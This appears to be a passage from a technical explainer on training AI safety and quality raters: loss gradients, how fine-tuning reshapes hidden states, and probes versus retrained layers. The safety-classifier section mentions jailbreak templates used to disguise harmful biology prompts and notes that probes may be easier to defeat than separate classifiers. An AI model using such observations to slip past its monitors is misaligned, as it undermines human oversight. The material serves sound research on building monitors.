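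The constant can differ from one prompt to the next, since both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. The loss doesn't require a score of 2 for an answer about warfarin to mean the same as a score of 2 for a recipe, so a developer who wants a cut-off for "safe" needs a different kind of label to set it.

The pairwise loss is closely related to binary cross-entropy. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) analyses it as logistic regression on the difference between two scores. With a linear head, that difference is $w \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$, so the training is the same as training a yes/no classifier on the difference vectors $h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}$, all labelled "yes".

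Yang, Ma and colleagues extended the loss to more than two answers by using the probability that the best answer wins against all the others. With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. They also put all the answers into one sequence, so the hidden state at the end of a later answer could depend on the earlier ones. Average accuracy rose from 54.0% to 64.8% with one base model, but only from 63.0% to 65.1% with another. Because such a score depends on the other answers in the sequence, it is less suitable for rating one answer by itself.

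### How the loss pulls on a hidden state

To reduce a loss, training computes its gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way. For binary cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the hidden state has a simple form. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial h}$$

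Since $s = w \cdot h + b$, the last factor is $w$. For the other factor, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $s$ is $1 - p$, and the derivative of $\log(1 - p)$ is $-p$. Putting these into the loss gives $-y(1 - p) + (1 - y)p$, which simplifies to $p - y$. So

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (p - y)\,w$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to $h$ lies along the head's weight vector $w$, and its size depends on the error, the gap between $p$ and the label $y$. A step against the gradient moves $h$ along $w$ and raises the score if the label is 1, or moves $h$ the opposite way and lowers the score if the label is 0. The gradient shrinks as $p$ approaches $y$.

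If a safe answer ($y = 1$) has hidden state $h = (1, 2)$, and the head has $w = (0.5, -0.2)$ and $b = 0$, the score is $0.5 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.1$, so $p = \sigma(0.1) \approx 0.525$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $h$ is $(0.525 - 1)\,w$, or about $(-0.238, 0.095)$. If $h$ could move freely, a gradient descent step with learning rate 1 would take it to about $(1.24, 1.90)$. The score would then be 0.238 and $p$ would be 0.559. If the answer were unsafe ($y = 0$), a step with the same learning rate would take $h$ to about $(0.74, 2.10)$ and lower $p$ to 0.487.

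The other two losses have the same structure. In the table, $q$ stands for $\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, the probability the model assigns to the labeller's choice.

| Label | Loss | Gradient with respect to the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Binary cross-entropy | $(p - y)\,w$ |
| Grade | Squared error | $(s - y)\,w$ |
| Pair | Bradley–Terry | $-(1 - q)\,w$ for the chosen answer, $(1 - q)\,w$ for the rejected one |

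### From the pull to the weights

The model computes the hidden state $h$ from the text, so training can move $h$ only by changing the model's weights. Backpropagation works out those changes. It starts at the last block below the head and calculates how a small change in each weight there would move $h$. Training then raises or lowers each weight, whichever moves $h$ in the direction that reduces the loss. Backpropagation also calculates how a change in the block's input would move $h$, which shows how the hidden states one block lower should change. It repeats the calculation for that block, and so on down the stack.

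*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that standard reward model training applies the loss only to the output at the final token. Training still changes the hidden states of earlier tokens, because the final token attends to them and gradients flow back through attention.

The changed weights then process every other text too. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, give a formula for the effect. For a single yes/no head, a small training step on $N$ examples changes the hidden state of text $j$ by approximately

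$$\Delta h_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa_{jn}\, w\,(y_n - p_n)$$

$\eta$ is the step size, and the matrix $\kappa_{jn}$ measures how far a weight change made for training example $n$ moves the hidden state of text $j$.

In the simplest network, where $h = Bx$ for an input vector $x$ and a weight matrix $B$, $\kappa_{jn}$ is the dot product $x_j \cdot x_n$. Suppose the safe answer above has the input vector $(0.6, 0.8)$. Its dot product with itself is 1, so training on that answer alone moves its hidden state exactly as in the free-moving example. The hidden state of an answer with input $(0.8, 0.6)$ moves 96% as far in the same direction, since $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.96$. The hidden state of an answer with input $(0.8, -0.6)$ does not move, since the dot product is 0. So if the model already represents an answer about ibuprofen and an answer about aspirin similarly,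 labelling the ibuprofen answer safe can also raise the rating of the aspirin answer, even if the aspirin answer is unsafe.

The size of the errors at the start of fine-tuning also affects how the hidden states change. Ren and colleagues show, under simplifying assumptions, that the average distance the hidden states move is at most a constant times the average starting error, though they call this bound loose. Developers can reduce the starting error by training the head alone first. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), small starting errors tend to stretch the hidden states gently, while large ones can distort them severely.

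Training a probe on a frozen model updates only the head, using the gradients $(p - y)\,h$ for $w$ and $p - y$ for $b$. In the example, a step of size 1 changes $w$ to about $(0.975, 0.750)$ and $b$ to 0.475, which raises $p$ from 0.525 to 0.95. This is a larger increase than moving $h$ produced, but the new head applies to every answer. A dangerous answer whose hidden state was also $(1, 2)$ would now get the same 0.95 probability of being safe, and only a change in the blocks below the head could separate the two answers.

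*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compares training a head on a frozen model with fine-tuning the model, using the same 2-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma and the same preference pairs. With 40,000 pairs, accuracy on new pairs from the same source was 63.9% for the frozen model and 68.8% for the fine-tuned one. With 400,000 pairs, it was 63.8% and 72.1%. The frozen model did not improve with ten times as much data, even though its head was nonlinear. This suggests that its hidden states limited its accuracy, at least for a small model and for labels as broad as "better".

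### When two answers are nearly the same

Pairwise training has a weakness that follows from these gradients. For the head's weights, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -(1 - q)\,(h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$$

For each pair of outputs, the size of the loss gradient on the scoring head is the error multiplied by the distance between the two hidden states. If the model is equally wrong about two pairs, but the hidden states are 2 apart in one and 0.1 apart in the other, the first pair changes the head 20 times as much.

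Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Distance Distracts* that much the same holds for the blocks below. If two answers have similar hidden states, the weight changes that would raise one score would also raise the other, so they nearly cancel when training tries to raise one and lower the other. For the blocks, the argument assumes that the network responds smoothly to changes, but measurements support the argument. Among pairs with nearly equal errors, gradients were larger when the hidden states were further apart.

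This is a problem because the hardest pairs are often the closest. A refusal and a harmful answer differ in almost every word, while a correct program and a broken one may differ in a single line. "You can take ibuprofen with warfarin" and "You can't take ibuprofen with warfarin" differ by one word. Xie and colleagues divided each pair's loss by the distance between its hidden states, measured relative to a running average. This improved their reward models, in some cases by more than 5% on a set of reasoning tests with many close pairs.

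Binary labels only partly avoid the problem. If two nearly identical answers in the same batch have opposite labels and both have $p$ near 0.5, their gradients for the head nearly cancel.

### Several criteria on one model

A developer who wants ratings for several criteria can attach several heads to the same hidden state. Yousefiramandi and Cooney did this for patents that could belong to more than one category, with one yes/no output per category and the binary cross-entropy losses added together. If criterion $k$ has head $w_k$, label $y_k$, predicted probability $p_k$ and importance $\lambda_k$, the gradient is

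$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(p_k - y_k)\,w_k$$

Each criterion pulls $h$ along its own direction, and the hidden state moves according to the sum.

Suppose the head in the earlier example, $w = (0.5, -0.2)$, rates safety and a second head, with weights $(0.4, 0.3)$, rates fluency. At $h = (1, 2)$ the fluency score is 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.731. If the answer is both safe and fluent, the fluency pull is about $(0.108, 0.081)$. It adds to the safety pull, and one free step raises the safety probability to 0.568, compared with 0.559 from the safety pull alone. If the answer is safe but clumsy, like the correct warning about warfarin, the fluency pull is about $(-0.292, -0.219)$. This conflicts with the safety pull, so the safety probability reaches only 0.534.

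The heads were the same in both cases, so whether two criteria help or hinder each other on a given answer depends on its labels as well as the heads' directions. These two heads point in broadly similar directions (their dot product is 0.14), so their pulls on $h$ agree when both labels are 1 and conflict when the labels differ. If the dot product were zero, moving $h$ along one head would leave the other score unchanged.

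Real hidden states have far more than two dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Randomly initialised heads therefore start out almost perpendicular, and training can keep them distinct if the labels for each criterion differ enough. But if fluent answers in the training data are nearly always safe, the fluency and safety heads can both reduce their losses by using the same direction. Training on one criterion can also interfere with another through the shared blocks, because a weight change that helps one head may harm another.

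LaMDA's training examples wrote each label as text, with the attribute's name just before its rating. Each attribute therefore had its own hidden state, but the same direction separated "1" from "0" for all of them. The transformer blocks had to learn to turn the attribute's name and the response into a vector on the correct side of the boundary between the two ratings.

A second head can do something other than rate outputs. Yang, Ding and colleagues kept the model's original token-prediction head alongside the reward head and trained both on the same hidden states. The extra loss pushed the hidden states to stay useful for generating text. Accuracy on new pairs from the same source rose from 72.1% to between 73.2% and 73.9%.

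Developers who need a single number must combine the heads' scores, and they can also learn the mixing weights from preferences. *ENCORE* (2025) combines scores for separate safety rules. Its gradient for each rule's mixing weight depends on the difference between that rule's scores for the two answers in each pair. If those differences are unrelated to which answer people preferred, the contributions from different pairs roughly cancel, and the rule's weight stays close to its initial value.

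## What happens to the hidden states during fine-tuning?

A single training step moves a text's hidden state along the head's weight vector, towards the side that matches the text's label. Fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, and each one also moves the hidden states of other texts, because all texts pass through the same weights. Researchers therefore have to measure the combined effect.

Many of the detailed measurements date from 2020 to 2022 and used BERT, a family of Google models, or its close relatives. These models are encoders, in which each token can receive information from the tokens before and after it. Classifiers usually read the hidden state of a special token at the front of the text, which can include information from everything that follows. Chatbots and most current raters are decoders, in which each token receives information only from earlier ones. BERT models are also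 tiny by current standards, so these older results need checking on newer models.

### Fewer clusters

In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) fine-tuned five models, with 4.4 million to 110 million weights, on each of five tasks: labelling words by part of speech, naming the grammatical relation between two words, two tasks on the meaning of prepositions, and sorting questions into 50 types. Each task trains a model to predict labels from hidden states, as a quality or safety rater does, although none of the tasks involves rating quality or safety.

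Their method comes from *DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021). At first, every labelled example is a cluster of its own. The algorithm finds the two closest clusters with the same label and merges them, unless the convex hull of the result would overlap with a cluster of another label. (The convex hull is the shape a rubber band would make around the points.) It repeats this until no permitted merge is left. Two hulls are separate if some weights $w$ and constant $b$ satisfy

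$$w \cdot h + b \ge 1 \ \text{ for every point in one cluster,} \qquad w \cdot h + b \le -1 \ \text{ for every point in the other}$$

Suppose each hidden state is a single number, with safe answers at 1, 2 and 6 and an unsafe answer at 4. The algorithm merges 1 and 2, but it can't add 6 because the merged cluster would cover 4. That leaves three clusters for two labels, and no single cut-off separates safe from unsafe. If fine-tuning moves the third safe answer from 6 to 3, two clusters are enough and a linear head can separate the two labels.

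Zhou and Srikumar measured accuracy by freezing the model both before and after fine-tuning and training a new two-layer classifier on each version's hidden states. Differences in accuracy therefore reflect changes in the hidden states rather than in the original head.

| Model and task | Labels | Clusters before | Clusters after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, question types | 50 | 399 | 51 | 68.1% | 84.0% |
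| Largest, question types | 50 | 162 | 51 | 85.2% | 90.4% |
| Smallest, parts of speech | 17 | 3,936 | 20 | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| Smallest, preposition functions | 40 | 402 | 40 | 74.1% | 74.4% |

Fine-tuning gathered examples with the same label into far fewer clusters, but the gain in accuracy varied greatly. When the labels were parts of speech, the number of clusters fell by more than 99%, but accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. A likely reason is that the clusters describe the training examples, which the model has already fitted, while accuracy is measured on new examples.

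Cluster counts are also less informative for large models. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any $d + 1$ points, however they are labelled, as long as no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. A linear head on 4,096-dimensional hidden states could therefore fit 4,000 safety labels even if the labels were random.

### Wider gaps

In the largest of the five models, the labels for every task except question types were linearly separable before fine-tuning. For these tasks, Zhou and Srikumar measured the width of the gap between each pair of label clusters. After fine-tuning, every label's cluster was further from its nearest neighbour.

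They found this surprising because a linear classifier could already separate the clusters. But the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as correct predictions become more confident, so training keeps changing the hidden states after the labels are separable.

Fine-tuning draws together examples that share a label, which can damage distinctions that the labels ignore. Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned the largest model separately on three tasks, then tested how well its hidden states separated 40 preposition functions. Training on the functions themselves widened the gap around all 40 labels and raised accuracy from 87.8% to 89.6%. Training on a related preposition task widened 27 gaps and narrowed 13, and accuracy was 88.5%. Training on parts of speech narrowed all 40 gaps, and accuracy fell to 83.2%. Part-of-speech labels put every preposition in the same class, so the training drew them together.

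Something similar could happen to a rater trained only on "gives no dangerous advice". The clumsy warning about warfarin and a well-written warning would have the same label, so training might draw their hidden states together. A fluency head added later would then have less information about fluency to use.

### Training and test data drift apart

Zhou and Srikumar also compared the layout of the training data with that of the test data. They listed the distances between all pairs of labels in each set, then calculated the correlation between the two lists. A correlation near 1 means that labels far apart in the training data are also far apart in the test data.

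Fine-tuning lowered the correlation in every measurable case. It fell most, from 0.82 to 0.44, in a 29-million-weight model trained on preposition functions. This was also the only one of the 25 combinations of model and task in which accuracy fell, from 86.3% to 85.1%.

They suggested that limiting the divergence might help ensure that fine-tuning improves accuracy, but said the idea needed more study. The evidence for it is thin, because the test set had 457 examples and the fall in accuracy amounts to about five more mistakes. On the other preposition task, the correlation for the largest model fell almost as far, from 0.82 to 0.52, while accuracy rose by nearly seven points. Still, the results are a reason not to judge a rater by how neatly its training examples separate, because new examples may be arranged quite differently.

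### Which layers change, and for which texts?

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fed the same texts to a 12-layer BERT model before and after fine-tuning to find which layers changed. At each layer, they took 5,000 tokens, calculated how similar each pair of hidden states was, and correlated the original model's similarities with the fine-tuned model's. This method ignores changes that don't affect these similarities, such as a rotation of the whole space.

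The top layers changed most, but how far down the change reached depended on the task. In a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the second-to-last layer still had a similarity of 0.84 to the original on Wikipedia sentences. In a model trained on reading comprehension, the layers above the seventh diverged sharply. Training on grammatical structure changed the model from about the fourth or fifth layer up.

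Merchant and colleagues then froze the lower layers and fine-tuned only the rest. Accuracy on the sentence-pair task dropped only when the freeze reached the last two layers. Reading comprehension got worse once three or fewer layers were being trained. This fits what Cunningham and colleagues found in a much newer model, where retraining only the last layer produced a rater nearly as good as one produced by retraining every layer.

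*Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (Phang, Liu and Bowman, 2021) compared the layers within each fine-tuned model, using three BERT-like models and twelve tasks. In two of the models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, the layers formed two blocks. Hidden states in the early block resembled those of the pre-trained model. Hidden states in the late block resembled each other but not those of any layer in the pre-trained model.

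If the late layers all compute much the same thing, some of them should be unnecessary. Phang and colleagues removed the top four layers from a RoBERTa model trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and connected the existing head to the layer below. Without further training, accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 95.5%. ELECTRA mostly lacked the two blocks of similar layers, and it did very badly after losing even a few layers. Phang and colleagues suspected that the cause was its pre-training, in which it learns to spot replaced words instead of predicting missing ones. Developers therefore can't assume that every fine-tuned rater will work without its top layers.

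Merchant and colleagues found that hidden states changed much more for texts from the same source as the training data than for Wikipedia sentences. The states changed about as much for new texts from that source as for the training texts, so the model had not simply memorised particular examples. The formula from Ren and colleagues would predict this pattern, because training on one text affects other texts in proportion to how similarly the network processes them.

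Training fits a rater's head to hidden states that fine-tuning has changed, but texts unlike the training data still produce hidden states close to the original ones. The head may not work well on both, a problem called feature distortion.

### Models trained on hate speech labels

Of these early studies, *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, by Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), comes closest to studying a safety rater. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and a multilingual version of RoBERTa on several tasks, including hate speech detection. At each layer, they sorted the hidden states of individual words into 600 clusters without using the labels. They called a cluster toxic if at least 95% of its words came only from sentences that people had labelled toxic.

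The pre-trained models had no such clusters, but fine-tuning produced them in the upper layers, including one in BERT's tenth layer that consisted of racial slurs. The lower layers kept many of their original clusters, except in ALBERT, where only the first two or three layers still overlapped with the pre-trained model. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so changing the upper layers also changes the lower ones.

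A toxic cluster can include words that aren't toxic. In an encoder, each word's hidden state can depend on the whole sentence, so even "the" may end up near other words from hateful sentences. But the models relied heavily on individual words, since adding one from a toxic cluster to a harmless sentence often changed the prediction to toxic.

Durrani and colleagues found no comparable clusters in the models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They suggested that this task depends on the relation between the sentences, whereas individual words give strong clues to sentiment and hate speech. The warfarin example is more like the sentence-pair task, because "Yes, you can take ibuprofen" is dangerous only because of the drug named in the question. The hate speech results may therefore be a poor guide to how a model learns to recognise bad medical advice.

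Durrani and colleagues also report that clusters matching grammatical categories largely disappeared from the upper layers after fine-tuning. Merchant and colleagues trained probes for eight linguistic properties on three fine-tuned models, and in 23 of the 24 comparisons the score changed by less than three points. Both results can be true, though they seem to conflict, because a clustering algorithm groups hidden states by their largest differences, while a probe can pick out a small difference and ignore the rest. After training on hate speech, toxicity may account for most of the distance between words' hidden states, while a probe can still detect the words' grammar.

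### Neural collapse

If training continues long after a classifier has fitted its training labels, the last layer's hidden states tend to gather at one point per class. Researchers call this neural collapse. In the limit, the hidden state of training example $i$ depends only on its label $y_i$:

$$h_i = \mu_{y_i}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average hidden state for class $c$. In the ideal case, with $K$ equally common classes and cross-entropy loss, the class averages also end up equally far apart. The cosine similarity between any two, measured from their common centre, is $-1/(K-1)$.

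Collapse doesn't harm a rater that only has to reproduce its training labels, but it would discard much of the information other raters need. If the labels were only "safe" and "unsafe", a slightly careless answer and a lethal one that were both labelled "unsafe" would have the same hidden state, so no head could recover which was worse.

Training on five grades as separate classes would keep more of the differences between answers, but it would lose the order of the grades. The hidden states for any two grades would have a cosine similarity of −0.25, so an answer graded 5 would be as far from a 4 as from a 1. Squared error on a single score avoids this because the score has to rise with the grade, but the hidden states for a weak 3 and a strong 3 would still merge.

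Collapse would also make the hidden states worse at predicting a second criterion, such as fluency. Suppose 80% of the safe answers in a training set are fluent, and 40% of the unsafe ones. If safety training has collapsed the hidden states to two points, the best possible fluency head gives every safe answer a 0.8 probability of being fluent, including the clumsy warning about warfarin, and every unsafe answer 0.4. To keep both distinctions, the developer would have to train on both criteria together, so that the hidden states could gather at four points, one for each combination of labels.

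Soft labels also help prevent collapse. An answer that 60% of labellers call safe needs a raw score of 0.41, while one that 90% call safe needs 2.20, so the two can't share a hidden state. Stopping training early helps too, as does keeping a second loss that depends on the detail that collapse would remove, such as the token-prediction loss that Yang, Ding and colleagues added to their reward model.

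Zhou and Srikumar's results look like a step towards collapse but don't establish that it occurred. Their method counts clusters and measures the gaps between them, but not how the points are arranged inside, so a cluster could be a single point or a wide cloud. They also found that the distances between labels after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.5 with the original distances, even in the higher layers. Under full collapse, all the distances would be equal, leaving no variation to correlate. This suggests that their models, trained for three to ten passes over the data, stopped short of full collapse. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a correlation can be high even when the remaining differences between distances are small.

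### Do decoder models change in the same way?

In the largest recent study, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models from 12 decoders of about 7 to 9 billion weights, using ten datasets of general instructions, code, mathematics and standard language tasks. This was instruction tuning, so the models learned to write good responses, not to rate anything.

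As in BERT, the weights changed most in the upper layers, but the correlation between weight change and performance was strongest about 60% of the way up the stack. This doesn't prove that changes in the middle layers improved performance, since a model that learns more from its data for some other reason might also change more there. But it gives developers a reason to test the middle layers before assuming that a rater needs changes only at the top.

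Harada and colleagues also compared the hidden states of 100 fine-tuned models with those of the 10 original models, using the final token of 9,974 prompts. The number of clusters fell, as it had in BERT, but the hidden states varied along more independent directions in nearly every model from the middle layers onwards. They interpret this as a simpler overall layout with more detail inside each cluster, which is the opposite of what neural collapse would produce.

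The difference may come from the training task. A model that writes responses chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so its hidden states must keep a lot of detail. A rater produces only one number, and its loss doesn't penalize discarding information that number doesn't depend on. Results from instruction tuning could therefore understate how much detail a rater loses.

The study is also hard to apply to raters because its labels recorded which dataset each prompt came from, not quality or safety. In one 7-billion-parameter model, Harada and colleagues measured the share of each prompt's 300 nearest neighbours that came from the same dataset as the prompt. After training on one set of mathematics problems, this share fell for every dataset except the two mathematical ones, so the other kinds of prompt became harder to tell apart.

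With BERT, by contrast, the hidden states of texts from elsewhere changed relatively little. One possible reason for the difference is that Harada and colleagues put every prompt into the same template and read the hidden state at the end of the template, so even an unfamiliar prompt resembled the training data in form.

Other work on decoders suggests that the effect depends on the training method. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measured how widely hidden states spread across different directions. They spread out during supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They became more compressed during reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. Of the three methods, direct preference optimisation is the closest to training a reward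 model because both use the same kind of data, but it adjusts how likely the model is to write each answer instead of training a separate score.

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) examined two faults in text-writing models, repetition and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Supervised fine-tuning substantially changed the patterns of hidden states linked to these faults. Training the models to earn higher rewards changed their behaviour but largely preserved the patterns. The reward is a signal used to improve the text-writing model, so the result doesn't show what happens inside the model that assigns the reward.

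None of these decoder studies measures a rater's hidden states before and after training on criterion labels, and such measurements seem to be scarce. The closest evidence comes from Yang, Ding and colleagues, whose fine-tuned reward model was clearly more accurate than a head on the frozen model. Training must have made the hidden states more useful for that task, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether it also erased distinctions needed for another criterion.

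A developer could test this with existing tools by fine-tuning a decoder on yes/no safety labels, freezing it, and training new heads to predict severity and fluency on answers that also have those labels. If the new heads did worse than heads trained on the original model, the safety training would have discarded information, or at least made it harder to extract. For a company that wants to use one fine-tuned model for several ratings, this test would be more informative than another measurement of safety accuracy.

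## How much of the rating can be read before fine-tuning?

Developers can turn a pre-trained model into a rater by training only a head, the last layer, LoRA matrices or every weight. If a linear head on the unchanged model does nearly as well as full fine-tuning, most of the rating could already be read from the hidden states. If it does much worse, the hidden states either lacked the information or contained it in a form that a linear head can't use.

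To see how the second case can arise, suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the drugs in the question are safe to combine and −1 if they are not. The second is 1 if the answer says they are safe to combine and −1 if it says they are not. The answer is correct when the coordinates match. For any linear score $s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + b$,

$$s(1,1) + s(-1,-1) = 2b = s(1,-1) + s(-1,1)$$

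If both correct answers scored higher than both wrong ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no linear head can separate the correct answers from the wrong ones, even though the hidden state contains everything needed to judge them. One more block could compute whether the coordinates match and store the result as a third coordinate, which a linear head could use. But if the model never learned in pre-training which drugs interact, the first coordinate would be missing, and a more complex head would not help.

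### Retraining one layer

Cunningham and colleagues tried several amounts of training on the largest model of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet family. The task was to detect prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. Using a list of permitted and restricted content, Claude 3.5 models wrote about 70,000 training prompts, half of them harmful. The team disguised some prompts, for example by translating them or putting them into jailbreak templates (stock wordings meant to get round a model's safeguards).

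About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biology questions, some disguised in ways the training data did not include. Another 2,500 had drawn harmful answers from a Claude model in an earlier exercise where people tried to break its defences.

The team's measure, log-space AUROC, is in effect the average share of harmful prompts caught at false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, with the rates spaced logarithmically. The range from 0.1% to 1% therefore counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. A classifier that catches 40% of harmful prompts throughout the first range and 80% throughout the second scores 0.60. If the rates were spaced evenly, it would score 0.76, because the second range is ten times as wide as the first.

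For comparison, the team fine-tuned four smaller models from the same family as separate classifiers. Running these takes about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much computation as running the largest model.

| Rater built on the largest model | Added computation | Log-space AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average over all tokens | 0.1% | Below the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
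| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About level with the 25% classifier |
| All layers retrained | 100% | Highest |

The 0.1% and 4.25% figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic does not disclose the model's architecture. Cunningham and colleagues write in their summary that the retrained layer outperforms the 25% classifier, but in their results they call the two similar.

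The first two probes learn their weights in the same way and differ in how they combine tokens. The moving-average probe gives each token a score $s_t$ and keeps a running value

$$E_t = \tfrac{1}{2}s_t + \tfrac{1}{2}E_{t-1}$$

The final score is the highest value that $E_t$ reaches. Four consecutive tokens with a score of 1 raise $E_t$ from 0 to 0.94 regardless of prompt length, but they barely change a plain average over a thousand tokens. Averaging was therefore the main reason for the plain average's poor result, since the hidden states already supported a much better rating.

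The retrained layer provides stronger evidence. It receives every token's hidden state from the frozen layers below, so it can use only the information in those states. It did much better than the probes, which suggests that much of what they missed was present in the frozen model. Retraining more layers, up to sixteen, showed no clear trend in performance, and these raters did slightly worse than the fully retrained model.

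A layer of a large model can do a lot of computation, though. In a 70-billion-weight model with 80 layers, each layer has more than 800 million weights. The retrained layer may have computed much of the rating itself, from information spread across many tokens in the frozen layers' output.

The partly retrained models also fitted the training data less well than smaller, fully trained models with the same test scores. Cunningham and colleagues think the larger, partly retrained models generalise better to unfamiliar prompts, which training error does not measure.

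A rater that uses little compute can also filter prompts for one that uses more. If the one-layer rater passes 5% of harmless prompts to the fully retrained model, the average harmless prompt takes $4.25 + 0.05 \times 100 = 9.25\%$ as much compute as running the fully retrained model every time. Cunningham and colleagues cut compute by more than a factor of ten in this way without a significant loss of performance.

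All of these raters scored only prompts, not answers, so the study is indirect evidence about rating outputs. It also didn't test direct attacks on the raters, since the people who wrote the 2,500 attack prompts were targeting other models and did not know about these classifiers. A probe could be easier to defeat than a separate classifier, because an attack on the chatbot also changes the hidden states that the probe uses.

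### The choice of layer and the size of the model

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained linear heads on four frozen Qwen3-VL models, with 2 to 32 billion weights, to score text about images. Most training pairs consisted of a real caption and an altered copy, which might change a red fence to a blue one. The heads were trained to score the real caption higher, so these pairs needed no human labels.

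They chose the layer for each head using Multimodal RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners, and then tested the heads on a second set, VL-RewardBench.

| Model size | Layers | Best layer for the head | VL-RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 28 | 4 below the top | 66.9% |
| 4 billion | 36 | 6 below the top | 68.0% |
| 8 billion | 36 | 12 below the top | 68.2% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 12 below the top | 72.4% |

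The largest model did best even though its head was trained on 15,000 pairs, compared with 60,000 for the 2-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. A linear head therefore seems to read more of the rating from larger models, at least in this family.

The last layer was never the best. In the 4-billion-parameter model, moving the head down six layers raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.3% on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, which exclude general questions about images and a safety category where the score depends largely on answer length. On VL-RewardBench, which was not used to choose the layer, accuracy rose only from 65.9% to 68.0%. A plausible reason is that the top layers specialise in predicting the next token, which makes some other distinctions harder to read.

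Even within one layer, developers can choose which values to probe. The usual hidden state is a running total, to which every attention step and every per-token step adds something. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on these individual additions in three models of 8 to 9 billion weights. On conversations about chemical weapons, probes on the output of the per-token steps scored 6.6 to 12 points higher in log-space AUROC (out of 100) than probes on the running total. On biological weapons, the best alternative to the running total scored 1.5 to 3.6 points higher. So if a probe on the usual hidden state fails, the information may still be easy to read from another part of the same model.

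The training labels can matter even more than the layer. Li and colleagues trained two raters from the 2-billion-parameter model on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a public set of preferences collected from AI models. For one they trained a head on the frozen model, and for the other they fine-tuned the whole model. A third rater also used a head on the frozen model, but was trained on 15,000 captions, each with one word changed.

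| Training pairs | What they trained | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | Head only | 57.7% | 67.2% |
| RLAIF-V | Whole model | 68.6% | 72.7% |
| One-word caption edits | Head only | 67.3% | 74.7% |

(The VL-RewardBench figures leave out 326 test pairs that overlap with RLAIF-V.)

On VL-RewardBench, the linear head trained on edited captions, with the model frozen, did at least as well as the fully fine-tuned model. The frozen hidden states therefore already held enough information for that accuracy, although the first two rows alone might suggest otherwise. Training on the RLAIF-V pairs had not produced a linear head that used that information.

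A badly trained head is an unlikely explanation. With the model frozen and a fixed penalty on large weights, the head's loss has a single minimum, so training can't get stuck in a poor solution. Li and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings on edited captions, and choosing among them changed benchmark accuracy by only 0.03 points.

Fine-tuning still led on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, with 61.3% against 57.4% for the head trained on edited captions. Both comparisons are based on single runs, and the edited captions contained more than twice as much text as the RLAIF-V answers.

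Full fine-tuning matched the frozen heads on Multimodal RewardBench only in models with at least 8 billion weights, and it trailed them on VL-RewardBench at 32 billion. Li and colleagues stopped the 32-billion run at step 150 of 400 but don't say why. It might have caught up with more training, or they might have stopped because it was getting worse. The VL-RewardBench result is therefore weak evidence that large models don't benefit from fine-tuning.

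### LoRA or every weight?

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, tested whether LoRA, which trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, does less to improve the hidden states. They used 29,095 examples to train an encoder and a decoder to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The two models had about 400 million weights each and were pre-trained on the same data. LoRA adjusted about 8 million weights and full fine-tuning 396 million. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe prompts and the accuracy on unsafe ones.

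At learning rates (step sizes) taken from earlier work, full fine-tuning scored 2 to 3 points higher than LoRA. On the encoder, it averaged 84.6% over 15 runs, compared with 82.6% for LoRA. Alderete and colleagues then tried six learning rates for each method on separate validation data. Both methods worked best at a quarter of the original rate, but LoRA was much more sensitive to the learning rate. At five times the original rate, LoRA scored 68.0% and full fine-tuning scored 83.2%.

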